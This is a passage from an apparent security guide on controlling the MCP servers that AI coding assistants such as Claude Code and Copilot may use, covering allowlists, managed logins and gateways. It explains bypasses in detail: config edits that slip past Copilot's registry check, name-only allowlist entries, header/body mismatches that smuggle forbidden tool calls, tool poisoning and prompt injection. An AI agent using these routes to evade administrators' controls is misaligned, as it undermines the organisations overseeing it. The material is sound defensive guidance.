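A user can extend the company's allowlist by adding servers to the allowlist in `~/.claude/settings.json`. To prevent this, the administrator must also set `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` to true, which makes Claude Code ignore every allowlist except the company's. The denylists still combine, so users can always block more servers for themselves.

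If an administrator turns that setting on but supplies no allowlist, it has no effect, and every server that passes the denylist loads. A similarly named setting, `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, covers permission rules, not MCP servers.

Claude Code exempts some servers from the allowlist, including its built-in servers and most of those the user's company supplies. It does check an entry in `managed-mcp.json` against the allowlist if the command, arguments, address or headers contain a variable, because the user's environment then helps determine what runs.

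### One server and three kinds of match

An entry in either list can identify a server by its name, its command or its address. Suppose a company wants to allow GitHub's server, which some developers reach over the network and others run locally from a script, in this example `/opt/mcp/github.js`. The table shows what happens when each entry is the only one in the allowlist.

| Allowlist entry | Server in the user's configuration | Result |
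| --- | --- | --- |
| `{"serverName": "github"}` | A stranger's server at `https://attacker.example/mcp`, with the label `github` | Loads |
| `{"serverName": "github"}` | GitHub's own server, with the label `gh` | Doesn't load |
| `{"serverCommand": ["node", "/opt/mcp/github.js"]}` | `node /opt/mcp/github.js` | Loads |
| `{"serverCommand": ["node", "/opt/mcp/github.js"]}` | The same command with `--verbose` at the end | Doesn't load |
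| `{"serverCommand": ["node", "/opt/mcp/github.js"]}` | The original command, with an environment variable that changes what `node` loads | Loads |
| `{"serverUrl": "https://api.githubcopilot.com/*"}` | `https://api.githubcopilot.com/mcp/`, with any label | Loads |
| `{"serverUrl": "https://api.githubcopilot.com/*"}` | The same host on port 8443 | Doesn't load |

A server's name is only a label that the user typed, so a name entry does not identify the server. Anthropic warns that such an entry "is not a security control" in either list.

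A command entry matches only if every argument is the same and in the same order. A rule like this in Cursor would have stopped the altered command in the MCPoison attack. It also blocks harmless variations, such as an `npx` command that adds or omits `-y`. But Claude Code doesn't compare the `env` block, and some environment variables change what `node` loads when it starts. An administrator who needs to control those values has to define the server in `managed-mcp.json`.

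Like Cursor's repaired approval check, an exact match doesn't notice edits to the script that the command starts.

Address entries accept `*` as a wildcard. If an entry gives no port, a full host name matches only the standard port (443 for `https`), while a host name containing `*` matches every port. Matching only the standard port is the safe behavior in an allowlist, but a denylist entry for `https://staging.example.com/*` doesn't block a server on port 8443 of that host. Blocking the host completely requires `*://staging.example.com:*/*`.

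An allowlist that mixes names with commands or addresses can also mislead administrators. Once the list contains a command entry, local servers have to match a command, and once it contains an address entry, remote servers have to match an address. But a list with only the name `github` and one command has no address entry, so it still allows any remote server labeled `github`. A careful list has at least one command, at least one address and no names.

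### When Claude Code can't read the rules

According to Anthropic, Claude Code refuses to start if a company's `managed-settings.json`, which usually contains the allowlist, isn't valid JSON. If the file is missing, Claude Code starts without the file's rules.

An administrator may try to protect the policy file by making it readable only by root. Claude Code runs as the ordinary user, so it cannot read the file. If the company has supplied no policy by another route, the session then starts with no restrictions. Someone has to run the `/status` command to see the failure.

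A company can also deliver its rules from Anthropic's servers or through device management. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that has any rules and ignores most settings from the others. The exceptions are the allowlist lock and denylist entries, which Claude Code honours from any administrator's source. With the lock on, an allowlist from Anthropic's servers replaces the one in the file, so if two teams each maintain one, only one may take effect.

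### Copilot's registry policy and its bypass

In September 2025, GitHub's first attempt at the same control let companies point Copilot at a private registry, a catalogue of approved servers that they hosted themselves (*Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders*, 2025). Under the "Registry only" policy, the preview edition of VS Code blocked any server that wasn't in the catalogue, but it checked local servers only by ID. GitHub called this a known limitation and promised to check commands, arguments and environment variables from October.

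The policy later came to the regular edition of VS Code. According to GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview*, Copilot checked remote servers there by name and address but still checked local ones only by name. GitHub advised companies with strict requirements to put only remote servers in the registry. In April 2026 the policy also came to Copilot's command-line tool.

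The weakness is easy to see in a configuration file. Suppose the registry contains Microsoft's Playwright server under the ID `microsoft/playwright-mcp`, and a developer writes this entry:

```json
"microsoft/playwright-mcp": {
  "type": "stdio",
  "command": "node",
  "args": ["/home/dev/other-program.js"]
}
```

The ID is on the list, so the entry passes, and VS Code starts a different program. Anyone who can change the project's shared configuration file can add the same entry for their colleagues.

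GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* now says that the registry check "can be bypassed by editing configuration files". It also says that the check matches servers only by name or ID, and it no longer recommends the registry for restricting access. GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* adds that the registry policy is still in preview and "not prioritized for development". A private registry is still useful for showing developers which servers the company has approved.

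Bos, a consultant, wrote in *Where the GitHub Copilot Extension Points Break Governance* (May 2026) that the policy applied to servers from VS Code's built-in gallery, while a developer who edited the configuration file by hand saw a single trust prompt before the server started. A VS Code extension could also bring its own servers. GitHub had described the policy as blocking unlisted servers when they run, so the two accounts conflict, but under either one a determined user could get around the policy.

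### The allowlists of August 2026

On 6 August 2026, GitHub released allowlists and denylists that match addresses and commands. Administrators put them in a `managed-settings.json` file, which GitHub can deliver with the user's Copilot account. Like Anthropic, GitHub describes name entries as a convenience and not a security control in *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings*.

Copilot converts two addresses to a standard form before comparing them. For instance, it decodes percent-encoded characters, so `%65vil` becomes `evil`. When matching commands, it compares the command and each argument. Environment variables, which GitHub had promised to check in 2025, don't appear in the published rule.

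| | Claude Code | GitHub Copilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allowlists from several sources | Combines them, unless the administrator sets the lock | Requires a server to be on every list |
| Denylists from several sources | Combines them | Combines them |
| Built-in servers | Skip the allowlist, but a denylist entry blocks most of them | Skip both lists |
| Rules in a file with broken JSON | Refuses to start | Blocks the servers it can't verify |

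Copilot's way of combining allowlists is safer because a user's list can only narrow the company's, and the administrator doesn't have to remember to set a separate lock.

GitHub says that the policies "fail closed", meaning that Copilot blocks a server when the configuration is malformed or it can't verify it. However, a machine that hasn't received the file has no restrictions from it, according to GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings*. Administrators can require Copilot to download fresh rules each time it starts, and VS Code then blocks Copilot's features until the download succeeds. To cover the first start on a new laptop, they have to install that requirement on the device itself.

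The allowlists at first covered VS Code, Copilot's command-line tool and its desktop app. On 18 August, GitHub (2026) extended them to the JetBrains code editors. If a company uses both a registry and an allowlist, the allowlist now takes precedence for servers that VS Code manages, according to Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*. Servers on the allowlist run even if the registry omits them, and servers listed only in the registry don't run. This rule took effect in VS Code 1.145, which Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) dates to 4 November.

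The registry policy still restricts nothing if VS Code's first attempt to download it fails. If a later download fails, VS Code now keeps the last policy it received.

### Other assistants on the same laptop

Each host reads only its own rules, so a company that supports four assistants has to write and test four sets, and a developer can still install a fifth assistant that none of them covers. *Enterprise Managed Settings*, from Amp, describes similar controls for Amp's coding assistant, in a different file at a different path.

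The problem can also arise inside one program. VS Code can run sessions with Claude and with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as well as with Copilot. The Claude and Codex sessions can't enforce Copilot's rules, so Microsoft disables them by default wherever a company has Copilot managed settings of any kind. Since VS Code 1.147 an administrator can turn them back on, but they then run without Copilot's MCP restrictions. Disabling them is a sound default, but it covers only sessions inside VS Code, and a developer can still start another assistant from a terminal.

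The best remedy is to use the company's ordinary device management to control which AI applications people can install. Otherwise, a strict server list for one assistant may push developers to another.

### Connectors and built-in servers

The lists apply to a user's claude.ai connectors when Claude Code runs in a terminal and fetches them itself. But in local sessions of Anthropic's desktop app, the app passes the connectors directly to Claude Code, and Anthropic says that no MCP setting applies to them, not even `managed-mcp.json`. An administrator has to block the connectors' tools in the company's claude.ai settings instead, or turn off Claude Code in the desktop app.

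Copilot's cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's machines, has a similar exception. The lists cover servers from user and repository settings but not those in a repository's custom agent profiles. For servers in these profiles, GitHub advises companies to use the agent's firewall to block the domains that those servers need.

Built-in servers are a smaller gap in Claude Code than in Copilot, because a denylist entry can turn off the one that controls the Chrome browser. In Copilot, GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* says neither list can block GitHub's own built-in servers, including the GitHub MCP server. A company worried about a leak like the one in the Pac-Man demonstration therefore can't use the lists to remove that server from Copilot.

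### Unmanaged devices and administrator rights

Rules in a file protect only the computers that receive the file. A contractor's own computer or a developer's home computer may hold the same passwords and code. Rules tied to a company account can also protect these computers, because Copilot and Claude Code can fetch them when the user signs in. They do not apply when the user signs in with a personal account on a personal computer.

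Developers often have administrator rights on their laptops because they need to install databases and other software. Anthropic points out that administrators can edit the rules. Device management software can restore the original rules on a schedule, but the laptop has no effective rules in the meantime. This matters little to a company worried mainly about careless choices, but more if an attacker gains the same rights.

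### Scripts and command-line tools

An MCP allowlist restricts MCP connections, but a coding assistant can usually run shell commands too, so it can reach the same services without an MCP server. If a company blocks an email MCP server, for example, a developer can write a short script that calls the email service with the same key and ask the assistant to run it.

Copilot has separate rules that let an administrator deny certain shell commands and web domains, or make it ask before using them. Once a company has set any such rule, Copilot asks for approval of supported operations that match none of them. Command rules have the same weakness as Flowise's filter, because a permitted program can often start a forbidden one.

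Bos described another route in Copilot's command-line tool. When a developer opened a project, the tool started any program in the project's `.github/extensions/` folder with no installation step, and such a program could approve tool calls on the user's behalf. These programs aren't MCP servers, so an MCP allowlist doesn't cover them. A malicious repository could use them to much the same effect as a poisoned server entry.

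### Approved servers that misbehave

The lists control which servers start but don't restrict what a server does afterwards. Neither product's matching rules cover the server's tool definitions, so the lists don't block a rug pull by a server at an approved address.

An allowlist can enforce version pinning for local servers across a company, which a written policy can't. If a company's only entry for `postmark-mcp` had named a harmless version, Claude Code would have blocked any developer's request for a newer one.

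GitHub's example doesn't use this advantage. Its sample allowlist approves `npx @playwright/mcp@latest`, so each new release from the package's publisher is approved in advance. The sample also omits the `-y` used in the Playwright entry shown earlier in Anthropic's format, so it would block the server for developers who use that common form of the command.

A sandbox can limit the harm from a bad server. Administrators can require Copilot to run local MCP servers in a sandbox that restricts file and network access. GitHub (2026) began a public preview of centrally managed sandbox rules for JetBrains editors in September. On macOS and Linux, the sandbox prevents programs from bypassing its rules on permitted hosts. On Windows, those rules depend on programs respecting the proxy settings, so a hostile server could bypass them. The local sandbox doesn't apply to remote servers because they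 run elsewhere.

### A fixed set or a filter

A fixed set of servers leaves less room for mistakes. An administrator can't forget the lock, rely on names or misjudge a port, and the file also sets the environment variables that a command entry ignores. A security team can read one short file to learn which servers Claude Code may start, apart from the exceptions above.

With a fixed set of servers in Claude Code, nobody can try a new server without an administrator. People who write MCP servers therefore can't start unfinished ones, which they need to do many times a day. The company also has to distribute a separate file to each group with different needs. Pluto Security found far more distinct servers across an organisation than on a typical device, so a single list for everyone would be long and give most people tools they never use.

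With a filter, the company approves a larger catalogue and each developer picks from it. Claude Code has no built-in catalogue that users can browse, so Anthropic suggests listing the approved servers and the commands that add them on an internal wiki, or distributing the servers as plugins. Approving another server means adding one line to the rules. Copilot picks up changes delivered through GitHub within about an hour, but the review beforehand may take days.

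Exact matching leads to support requests, for example when a developer copies a command from a server's website and it differs from the approved one by a single argument. When a user tries to add a forbidden server, Claude Code displays a message that company policy doesn't allow it, but a forbidden server that was already configured disappears from the list without explanation. Anthropic advises administrators to warn users before introducing a restriction.

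In Copilot, teams can replace the company's default lists with their own if the company permits it. Someone who belongs to several teams gets the least restrictive value among them (GitHub, 2026). An engineer who joins an experimental team for a month may therefore work on the payment system under that team's looser rules.

For office staff who use a few known tools, the fixed set is the better choice. For programmers, a locked allowlist with exact addresses and pinned commands gives most of the same protection and leaves some choice, if somebody answers requests quickly. If a request takes two weeks, a developer with a deadline can easily switch to a script or a second assistant that the rules don't cover. A server blocked in Claude Code but running in Cursor is worse for the security team than an approved one, because the team no longer knows about it.

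## Enterprise-Managed Authorization and the company login system

An allowlist on a laptop restricts only the assistant that reads it. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension to MCP, instead lets the company's identity provider decide which employees may reach a remote server and through which clients. If the server accepts no other login, an unapproved assistant gets no access token, whichever laptop it runs on.

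The Model Context Protocol project declared the extension stable in June 2026. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes the more general scheme behind it, which the login vendor Okta promotes as Cross App Access. Parecki works for Okta, and Campbell for its competitor Ping Identity. In late October 2026, the document was still a working draft at the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, so details that the stable extension depends on may still change.

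### Who approves the connection

Suppose Tomas joins a company that uses single sign-on. He logs in once to the identity provider, which then confirms his identity to the issue tracker, the chat service and the wiki. When he connects his coding assistant to the tracker through the ordinary OAuth login, he approves the connection himself on the tracker's consent page. The identity provider may record that he logged in to the tracker, but it gets no record that he gave the assistant access.

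| | Tomas consents alone | The company manages the login |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who approves the connection | Tomas, on the tracker's consent page | An administrator, in the identity provider |
| Which tracker account the assistant uses | Whichever one Tomas picks, including a personal one | The one that matches his company identity |
| What the identity provider can record | At most a login to the tracker | A grant for this employee, client and server |
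| How the client renews its access | Often with the tracker's login server alone | By asking the identity provider again |

Without Enterprise-Managed Authorization, a new employee might have to approve dozens of services one by one. Tabata and Obuchi (2026) warn in *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* that people who see many such requests start approving them blindly.

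### One login, token by token

Under Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, the same connection involves the client, the identity provider, the tracker's login server and the tracker's MCP server. Tomas takes part only in the first step.

1. Tomas signs in to the assistant through the identity provider. The client receives an ID token, a signed statement of who has logged in. It may also receive a refresh token, with which it can renew the ID token later without Tomas.
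2. The client sends the ID token back to the identity provider and asks for a grant for the tracker. It names the tracker's login server, and it can also name the MCP server and the permissions it wants.
3. The identity provider checks that it issued the ID token to this client. It then applies the company's policy, for example by looking at Tomas's groups and role. It can refuse, allow fewer permissions than the client requested, or demand a stronger login first.
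4. If the policy allows the connection, the identity provider signs a grant and returns it to the client.
5. The client proves its own identity to the tracker's login server and presents the grant. The login server checks the signature, the issuer and the expiry time, and that the grant names both this login server and this client. It can narrow the permissions again under the tracker's own rules.
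6. The login server returns an access token.
7. The client attaches the access token to every request it sends to the tracker's MCP server.

The contents of an invented grant for Tomas might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "tomas-4821",
  "aud": "https://auth.tracker.example",
  "client_id": "coding-assistant",
  "resource": "https://mcp.tracker.example",
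  "scope": "tickets.read",
  "jti": "9e43-0017",
  "iat": 1796115600,
  "exp": 1796115900
}
```

The first line identifies the company's identity provider, `sub` identifies Tomas, and `aud` specifies the only login server that may accept the grant. The grant lets one client read tickets on one MCP server. `jti` is a serial number, and the last two lines are the issue and expiry times in seconds, five minutes apart.

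| Token | Who issues it | Who accepts it | Lifetime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ID token | Identity provider | The client, then the identity provider in step 3 | Set by the identity provider |
| Refresh token | Identity provider | Identity provider | Long in Claude's case |
| Grant | Identity provider | The tracker's login server | 300 seconds in Parecki and colleagues' example |
| Access token | The tracker's login server | The tracker's MCP server | 86,400 seconds, or one day, in the same example |

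Parecki and colleagues have the tracker's login server issue the access token. The identity provider could in principle issue it, but this way the tracker's owner keeps control over access to its own data. Because the token comes from the login server, the MCP server has no direct link to the identity provider and never checks with it whether Tomas still works there.

### Fewer steps for an attacker to abuse

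This exchange avoids the most common flaw that Zhou and colleagues found in their scan, which was open registration with any redirect address. The tracker's login server doesn't send a one-time code through the browser, so an attacker has no redirect address to replace. The client also can't register itself on the spot because, according to Anthropic, the identity provider puts a fixed client ID into each grant and the login server must already have that ID on record.

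The benefit is incomplete while a server also offers the ordinary login, because an attacker can still send Tomas a link to the old login page. WorkOS, which sells login software, expects server makers to run both logins for some time (*Enterprise-managed auth is GA and your MCP server needs a new grant*, 2026).

The login server must also keep a list of trusted identity providers for each customer and reject a grant from any other provider, even if the signature is valid. Otherwise, an attacker could set up their own identity provider and issue a grant that names Tomas. Anthropic advises developers to use an existing product for these checks instead of writing their own, which is sensible given how many servers in the scan mishandled the older login.

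Parecki and colleagues recommend the exchange only for clients that can keep a credential secret, and advise others to use the ordinary login with a consent page. A program on a laptop, such as a coding assistant that runs entirely on the developer's machine, usually can't keep a credential secret, because anyone with a copy of the program can extract it. WorkOS describes Claude as using either a credential that Anthropic holds or a metadata document.

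### When Tomas leaves

When an administrator disables a departing employee's account in the identity provider, the employee can no longer obtain new grants. According to Anthropic's help pages for administrators, an existing session ends only when the access token expires or someone revokes it. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes revocation as taking effect "immediately across all MCP clients", which is true only of new grants.

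| What Tomas had | What happens after 17:00 |
| --- | --- |
| The ability to get new grants, for every server that takes part | Ends at once |
| An access token for the tracker | Works until it expires or the tracker revokes it |
| A connection he approved himself through the ordinary login | May continue until someone revokes it or closes his tracker account |
| An API key in a configuration file | Works until someone revokes the key |
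| A local server on his own computer | Keeps running with whatever key it holds |

The delay for the second row can be slightly longer than the life of one access token, because a client that obtained a grant just before 17:00 could exchange it for a new access token until 17:05. With the lifetimes in Parecki and colleagues' example, the assistant could then read tickets until 17:05 on Saturday, or until 18:05 on Friday if access tokens lasted an hour.

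Short-lived access tokens don't inconvenience users here, because the client can fetch new grants in the background. Anthropic therefore tells administrators in *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* that they can shorten the tokens' lifetimes. Its developer guide specifies that whoever runs the server's login service sets the lifetime. A customer can therefore shorten the delay only if the tracker's owner offers that setting.

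The login server "should not" issue a refresh token in this exchange. If it did, the client could renew its access without going back to the identity provider, and disabling Tomas's account there would no longer end that access. Before relying on the extension to cut off departing employees, a company should ask each supplier how long its access tokens last and whether it issues refresh tokens. For an urgent dismissal, the administrator should also revoke Tomas's tokens at each service and close his accounts there.

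If Tomas moved to another department instead, his assistant would keep its old permissions until the access token expired. At the next renewal, the identity provider would apply the rules for his new groups.

### Support at the end of 2026

A company benefits only if its identity provider, its AI application and the server's login service all support the extension, and few products do so far.

Claude has the most complete support for Enterprise-Managed Authorization. According to WorkOS, this support became generally available on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans on 24 August 2026. It covers Claude's chat application, Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Okta is the only identity provider it supports, so companies that use Microsoft Entra can't use it yet. Microsoft has added the extension to VS Code as a preview. An administrator sets the identity provider by policy,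 and each server has to be opted in through its configuration entry.

Anthropic lists ten connectors that administrators can manage this way: Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Datadog, Figma, Granola, Linear, Notion, Slack and Supabase. Anthropic counted more than 950 servers in its public directory in July, so roughly 1% take part. The ten include some of the most widely used office services, which makes the extension more useful than that percentage suggests. GitHub's server is not among them, although SC Media's *Okta* reports that Okta used a GitHub account in a stage demonstration in September. The same report describes industry adoption as slow.

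Supabase, a database service, used to let only the owners of an organisation's account authorise the connection to Claude (Supabase, 2026). Its head of security, Bil Harmer, said in Anthropic's announcement that the alternative was to give everyone on the team personal access tokens. Now that Supabase supports the extension, an administrator connects the service once, and each employee's assistant gets the employee's existing permissions. The extension doesn't govern fixed keys such as these tokens, but here it removed a reason to distribute them.

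Okta includes the feature in its core single sign-on product at no extra cost. In November, Okta added support for other companies' identity providers, such as Ping and Descope, to its separate product for managing AI agents. This helps a corporate group whose subsidiaries use different login systems, but it doesn't make Ping a supported choice in Claude. Keycloak, a free identity provider that companies can run themselves, has an experimental version of the feature. Tabata and Obuchi, who work for Hitachi and contribute to Keycloak, invite people to try it in a test environment, and Keycloak's *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* warns against using it in production.

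Model Context Protocol's public list of compatible clients, which volunteers maintain, is an unreliable guide to support for Enterprise-Managed Authorization. In July, the *Extension Support Matrix* listed only Archestra.AI as supporting the extension, although Anthropic had already launched it in Claude.

### Ways around the managed login

Enabling the extension does not disable the ordinary login, and in Claude an administrator can leave both active for a connector. Claude then tries the managed login first and asks the user to sign in individually if it fails, so people can keep working when the identity provider has a fault. Claude presumably treats a policy refusal as a failure too, so an administrator who wants to stop users from getting around a refusal should require the managed login for that connector.

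That requirement applies only inside Claude. Tomas could still connect Cursor to the same tracker with an ordinary login, unless the tracker itself requires the managed one. The extension lets a server require the managed login for every client, which closes the gap left by the allowlists. A company should therefore look for this option in the tracker's settings for the company's accounts.

Employees can add personal connectors in Claude alongside those the company provides. The identity provider does not control the personal connectors, so a company that wants to restrict them needs controls on the device or in Claude's settings.

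### Servers and actions outside its reach

A server without a login never requests a token, so the client never presents a grant. Servers that accept a fixed key don't use the grant either. These two groups made up almost 70% of the servers in Zhou and colleagues' scan, and their operators would have to build an OAuth login before the extension could help.

Enterprise-Managed Authorization does not cover local servers, because the login rules in the Model Context Protocol specification apply only to remote ones. The extension would not have stopped `postmark-mcp` from leaking its users' emails.

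The identity provider also doesn't check what the assistant does once it is connected. InfoQ (2026) cites an article by Ehsan Hosseini, who distinguishes controlling connections from controlling individual actions and argues that the extension doesn't replace separate rules for sensitive actions. The identity provider's record can show that Tomas's assistant obtained a grant for the tracker on Friday morning, but the ticket it closed an hour later appears only in the tracker's own log.

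Permissions in the grant set an outer limit. If GitHub's server had supported the extension in the Pac-Man demonstration, a read-only grant could have had the same effect as the server's read-only mode. A grant that also allowed writing would have let the pull request through, because the identity provider never receives the pull request's text. Parecki and colleagues allow more detailed permissions, such as a list of actions and the addresses they apply to, but the identity provider still fixes them before the first call.

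Central approval can make prompt injection more harmful. Under the ordinary login, Tomas's assistant reaches only the services he has connected. With the managed login, it can have Slack, Notion and the company's database from his first day, so an attacker who plants a malicious message can reach more private data and has more places to send it. Anthropic lets administrators choose connectors and permissions for each role, and they should keep the set small. Deciding whether a particular message may be sent through Slack requires checking the call itself, which a gateway can do.

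## A gateway that puts many servers behind one address

A gateway can check an individual call because it receives the call before the server does. Suppose a software company keeps its code on GitHub, rents a ticket system from another company and runs its own customer database. All three have MCP servers. Without a gateway, every developer's configuration file needs three entries, and every laptop ends up with credentials for three services. With a gateway, the file needs one entry:

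```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "company": {
      "type": "http",
      "url": "https://gateway.company.example/mcp"
    }
  }
}
```

The gateway acts as an ordinary remote server to the assistant and as an ordinary client to the three upstream servers. *How DoorDash Built a Centralized Gateway for AI Agent-Tool Access* (Kodwani and Vlasov, 2026) describes such a gateway at DoorDash, the delivery company where Kodwani and Vlasov work as engineers. It consists of a proxy, which handles the requests, and a registry, which lists the servers with their owners, rules and tools.

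### One call from sign-in to log entry

Mara, a developer at the company, has fixed a bug and asks her assistant to close ticket WEB-377.

She first signs in through the usual OAuth login, and her assistant receives an access token that is valid only for the gateway.

The assistant then requests the list of tools. The gateway collects the lists of the three upstream servers, removes the tools that Mara's group may not use and merges the rest. It also renames them, because two servers may both offer a tool called `search`. The NSA warns that attackers have used such name collisions to get their own code loaded in place of a genuine tool. The usual remedy is to put the server's name in front:

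| Upstream server | The tool's own name | Name in Mara's list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub | `issue_read` | `github_issue_read` |
| GitHub | `merge_pull_request` | Left out |
| Ticket system | `close_ticket` | `tickets_close_ticket` |
| Ticket system | `delete_project` | Left out |
| Customer database | `run_query` | `customers_run_query` |

The model picks `tickets_close_ticket`, and the assistant sends the call with Mara's token. The gateway checks that the token is meant for it and hasn't expired, then looks for a rule that lets this user call this tool. It has to check the rules again even though it already left the forbidden tools out of the list, because a client can send any tool name. DoorDash's gateway applies its rules both when it lists tools and when it receives a call. The rules can also depend on which assistant makes the call and on whether the tool writes or only reads.

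Next the gateway sets Mara's token aside and attaches a credential that the ticket system accepts. DoorDash uses four kinds, and all of them would have a use in the example company:

| Credential | How the gateway gets it | Use in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's own OAuth token | Runs the login once and stores the token encrypted | Closing a ticket or opening a pull request as Mara |
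| A shared token | Keeps a vendor's key in its own secret storage | A service that issues one key per customer |
| A team account | Obtains short-lived credentials that belong to no person | A nightly job that closes old tickets |
| Internal identity | Passes on the verified identity of the caller | The company's own database |

For the ticket system, the gateway uses Mara's own OAuth token. The first time she needs the token, the gateway pauses the call, shows her a link to the ticket system's login page and finishes the call once she has approved. If her assistant can't display the prompt, it receives an error message containing the link. The ticket system's token never reaches her laptop.

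The gateway changes the tool's name back to `close_ticket` and forwards the call. The ticket system closes the ticket under Mara's account and returns a line of text.

Before passing the text on, the gateway can remove personal data, cut off an answer that is far too long, or search for instructions aimed at a model. The text "Ticket WEB-377 closed." contains nothing to remove or flag. But if Mara had asked for a summary of a customer's complaint, this check would be the company's last chance to catch an injected instruction before the model read it.

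Finally, the gateway writes a log entry. An invented one might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-04T10:42:17Z",
  "call_id": "7f3a-5521",
  "user": "mara-2207",
  "agent": "coding-assistant",
  "server": "tickets",
  "tool": "close_ticket",
  "decision": "allowed",
  "credential": "user_oauth",
  "status": "ok",
  "milliseconds": 412
}
```

DoorDash records roughly these fields, along with the size of the request and response, the team that owns the tool and, where the upstream service reports it, the cost. The NSA recommends recording more, including the exact inputs of every call and, where feasible, a fingerprint of the result. Full inputs make investigations much easier, but they also put customers' names and anything else people type in the log. A company could reasonably keep full inputs for calls that write or send something and only a fingerprint of the inputs for other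 calls.

### Why the gateway may not pass Mara's token on

A simpler gateway would forward whatever token the assistant sent, which the specification forbids for a gateway as for any other MCP server.

Suppose the company's login server gave Mara a single token that the gateway, GitHub, the ticket system and the database all accepted. Her assistant, or a thief who copied the token from her laptop, could then call the ticket system directly, bypassing the gateway's rules and log. Each upstream service would also receive a token that worked on the other two, so a dishonest employee at the ticket company could read Mara's code. Model Context Protocol's security guidance covers both dangers, under the headings of bypassed controls and broken trust boundaries. According to the guidance, a gateway that starts as a plain relay may also need controls later, and separate tokens make them easier to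 add.

Some developers consider the ban too strict. peteski22 (2025) compares MCP with ordinary API gateways, which check a token's issuer, intended recipient and expiry date and then forward it. The post also quotes a complaint that enterprises would struggle to add another layer of OAuth. The extra layer does add work, because someone has to set up a login between the gateway and every upstream service, then store and renew the resulting tokens for every employee.

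In peteski22's sketch, the token names the upstream service as its recipient. The check would catch a token meant for some other service, but Mara's assistant would still hold a credential that the upstream service accepts. The gateway's rules would therefore bind her only if the gateway were the only way to reach that service. A company can arrange this for its own database with a firewall, so the argument is fairly strong there, but it is much weaker for GitHub, which accepts connections from anywhere on the internet.

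### The routing headers of July 2026

Until July 2026, an MCP request over the network carried the name of its method and tool only in the message body. A gateway had to parse that body to learn whether a request listed tools or called one. Clients must now repeat both in HTTP headers, the short labelled lines that come before the body:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: tickets_close_ticket
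```

Matt Carey of Cloudflare points out that a rate limiter or web firewall can act on these headers the same way it does for every other API (InfoQ, 2026). The example company could limit `customers_run_query` to ten calls a minute per person even if its rate limiter has no support for MCP. A server can also mark some of a tool's inputs to be copied into headers, such as the region where a database query should run. Model Context Protocol's proposal for the headers warns server makers not to mark passwords or personal data, because equipment along the way can read and log them.

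The proposal saves load balancers less work than it suggests. According to the proposal, they have to decrypt the connection and then parse the whole body. HTTPS encrypts the headers too, so they still have to decrypt the connection and avoid only the parsing.

The client writes both the headers and the body, and nothing forces them to match. agentgateway (2026), an open-source gateway project, gives the example of a support assistant that is allowed to call only the harmless `echo` tool on a server that also offers `printEnv`. An attacker, or an assistant misled by injected text, puts `echo` in the header and calls `printEnv` in the body. A proxy that reads only the headers lets the call through.

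The specification therefore requires any server that processes the body to compare it with the headers and reject a mismatch. A header-only proxy relies on the upstream server to do this. A server written for an older version of the protocol doesn't check the headers and runs whatever the body specifies. The proposal advises equipment that enforces rules on copied header values to check the protocol version first and reject requests that use a version from before the change. It also forbids treating those values as trusted input for security decisions.

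The agentgateway project has a stake in this argument because its product reads the body, but the argument is right. The example company's gateway has to read the body anyway, to change `tickets_close_ticket` back to `close_ticket` and to inspect inputs. The headers mainly help simpler equipment in front of the gateway, which can reject a flood of requests before they reach it.

### What the company can do with one merged list

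The gateway assembles the tool list for each user, so it can give different groups different tools. Developers might get GitHub and the ticket system, while support staff get the ticket system and a tool that looks up one customer at a time. DoorDash calls such a set a bundle. Each bundle has its own address and can include tools from several servers. Kodwani and Vlasov note that an outside server may publish hundreds of tools when a workflow needs five, and that the rest often include administrative and destructive actions.

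Bundles also let a company judge tools in combination. Support staff read text from strangers, so their bundle shouldn't include the private code or a tool that posts in public. Amazon's internal registry makes this check automatically, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. It sorts servers by Willison's three ingredients and scans AI agents' set-ups for dangerous combinations.

The gateway can also pin tool definitions for everyone at once, using the fingerprint check that Invariant Labs recommends to hosts. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) advises including each tool's input format in the fingerprint along with its description. One approval then covers the whole company, and a rug pull fails for all users. A supplier's harmless typo correction also triggers the alarm, so someone has to read the changes promptly.

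Pinning misses two kinds of attack. If the description was malicious when the company first approved it, pinning locks in the malicious text. The code behind a definition can also change while the definition stays the same, as happened with `postmark-mcp`.

A gateway makes it much quicker to cut off a bad server. An administrator disables one entry, and the next call to that server fails for every user, with no change on any laptop. The gateway still holds tokens for the service, so the administrator should revoke those at the service too. If a company's users had reached `postmark-mcp` through a gateway, the company could have cut it off within a minute of reading the news. The gateway's log would have listed every email sent through the server and who sent it, but not the blind copies, because the server added those after the gateway had forwarded the call.

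### Accounts from Microsoft, DoorDash and Uber

Microsoft described its internal rules for MCP in February 2026 on Inside Track, a blog about its own IT. The Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP* summarises a talk by Uber's engineers on Uber's internal rules.

| | Microsoft | DoorDash | Uber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | Describes its methods without figures | More than 200 servers, used by more than 30 agents and services and thousands of employees | More than 1,500 agents active each month, more than 5,000 engineers and 10,000 internal services |
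| Traffic | No figures | Millions of tool calls a week | 60,000 agent runs a week |
| Approval of a server | Security, privacy and responsible-AI reviews | Self-service registration in minutes, with a choice of approved tools | Code changes that pass a security scan; stricter checks for outside servers |

Microsoft recommends that every remote server sit behind its gateway. Before a server goes into the catalogue, its owner declares which tools it offers, what data it touches and where it runs. Reviewers record its tool descriptions and test it for prompt injection and tool poisoning. When an assistant connects later, Microsoft blocks the call if the descriptions no longer match the approved ones. Administrators can also block only a server's destructive actions and still allow reading.

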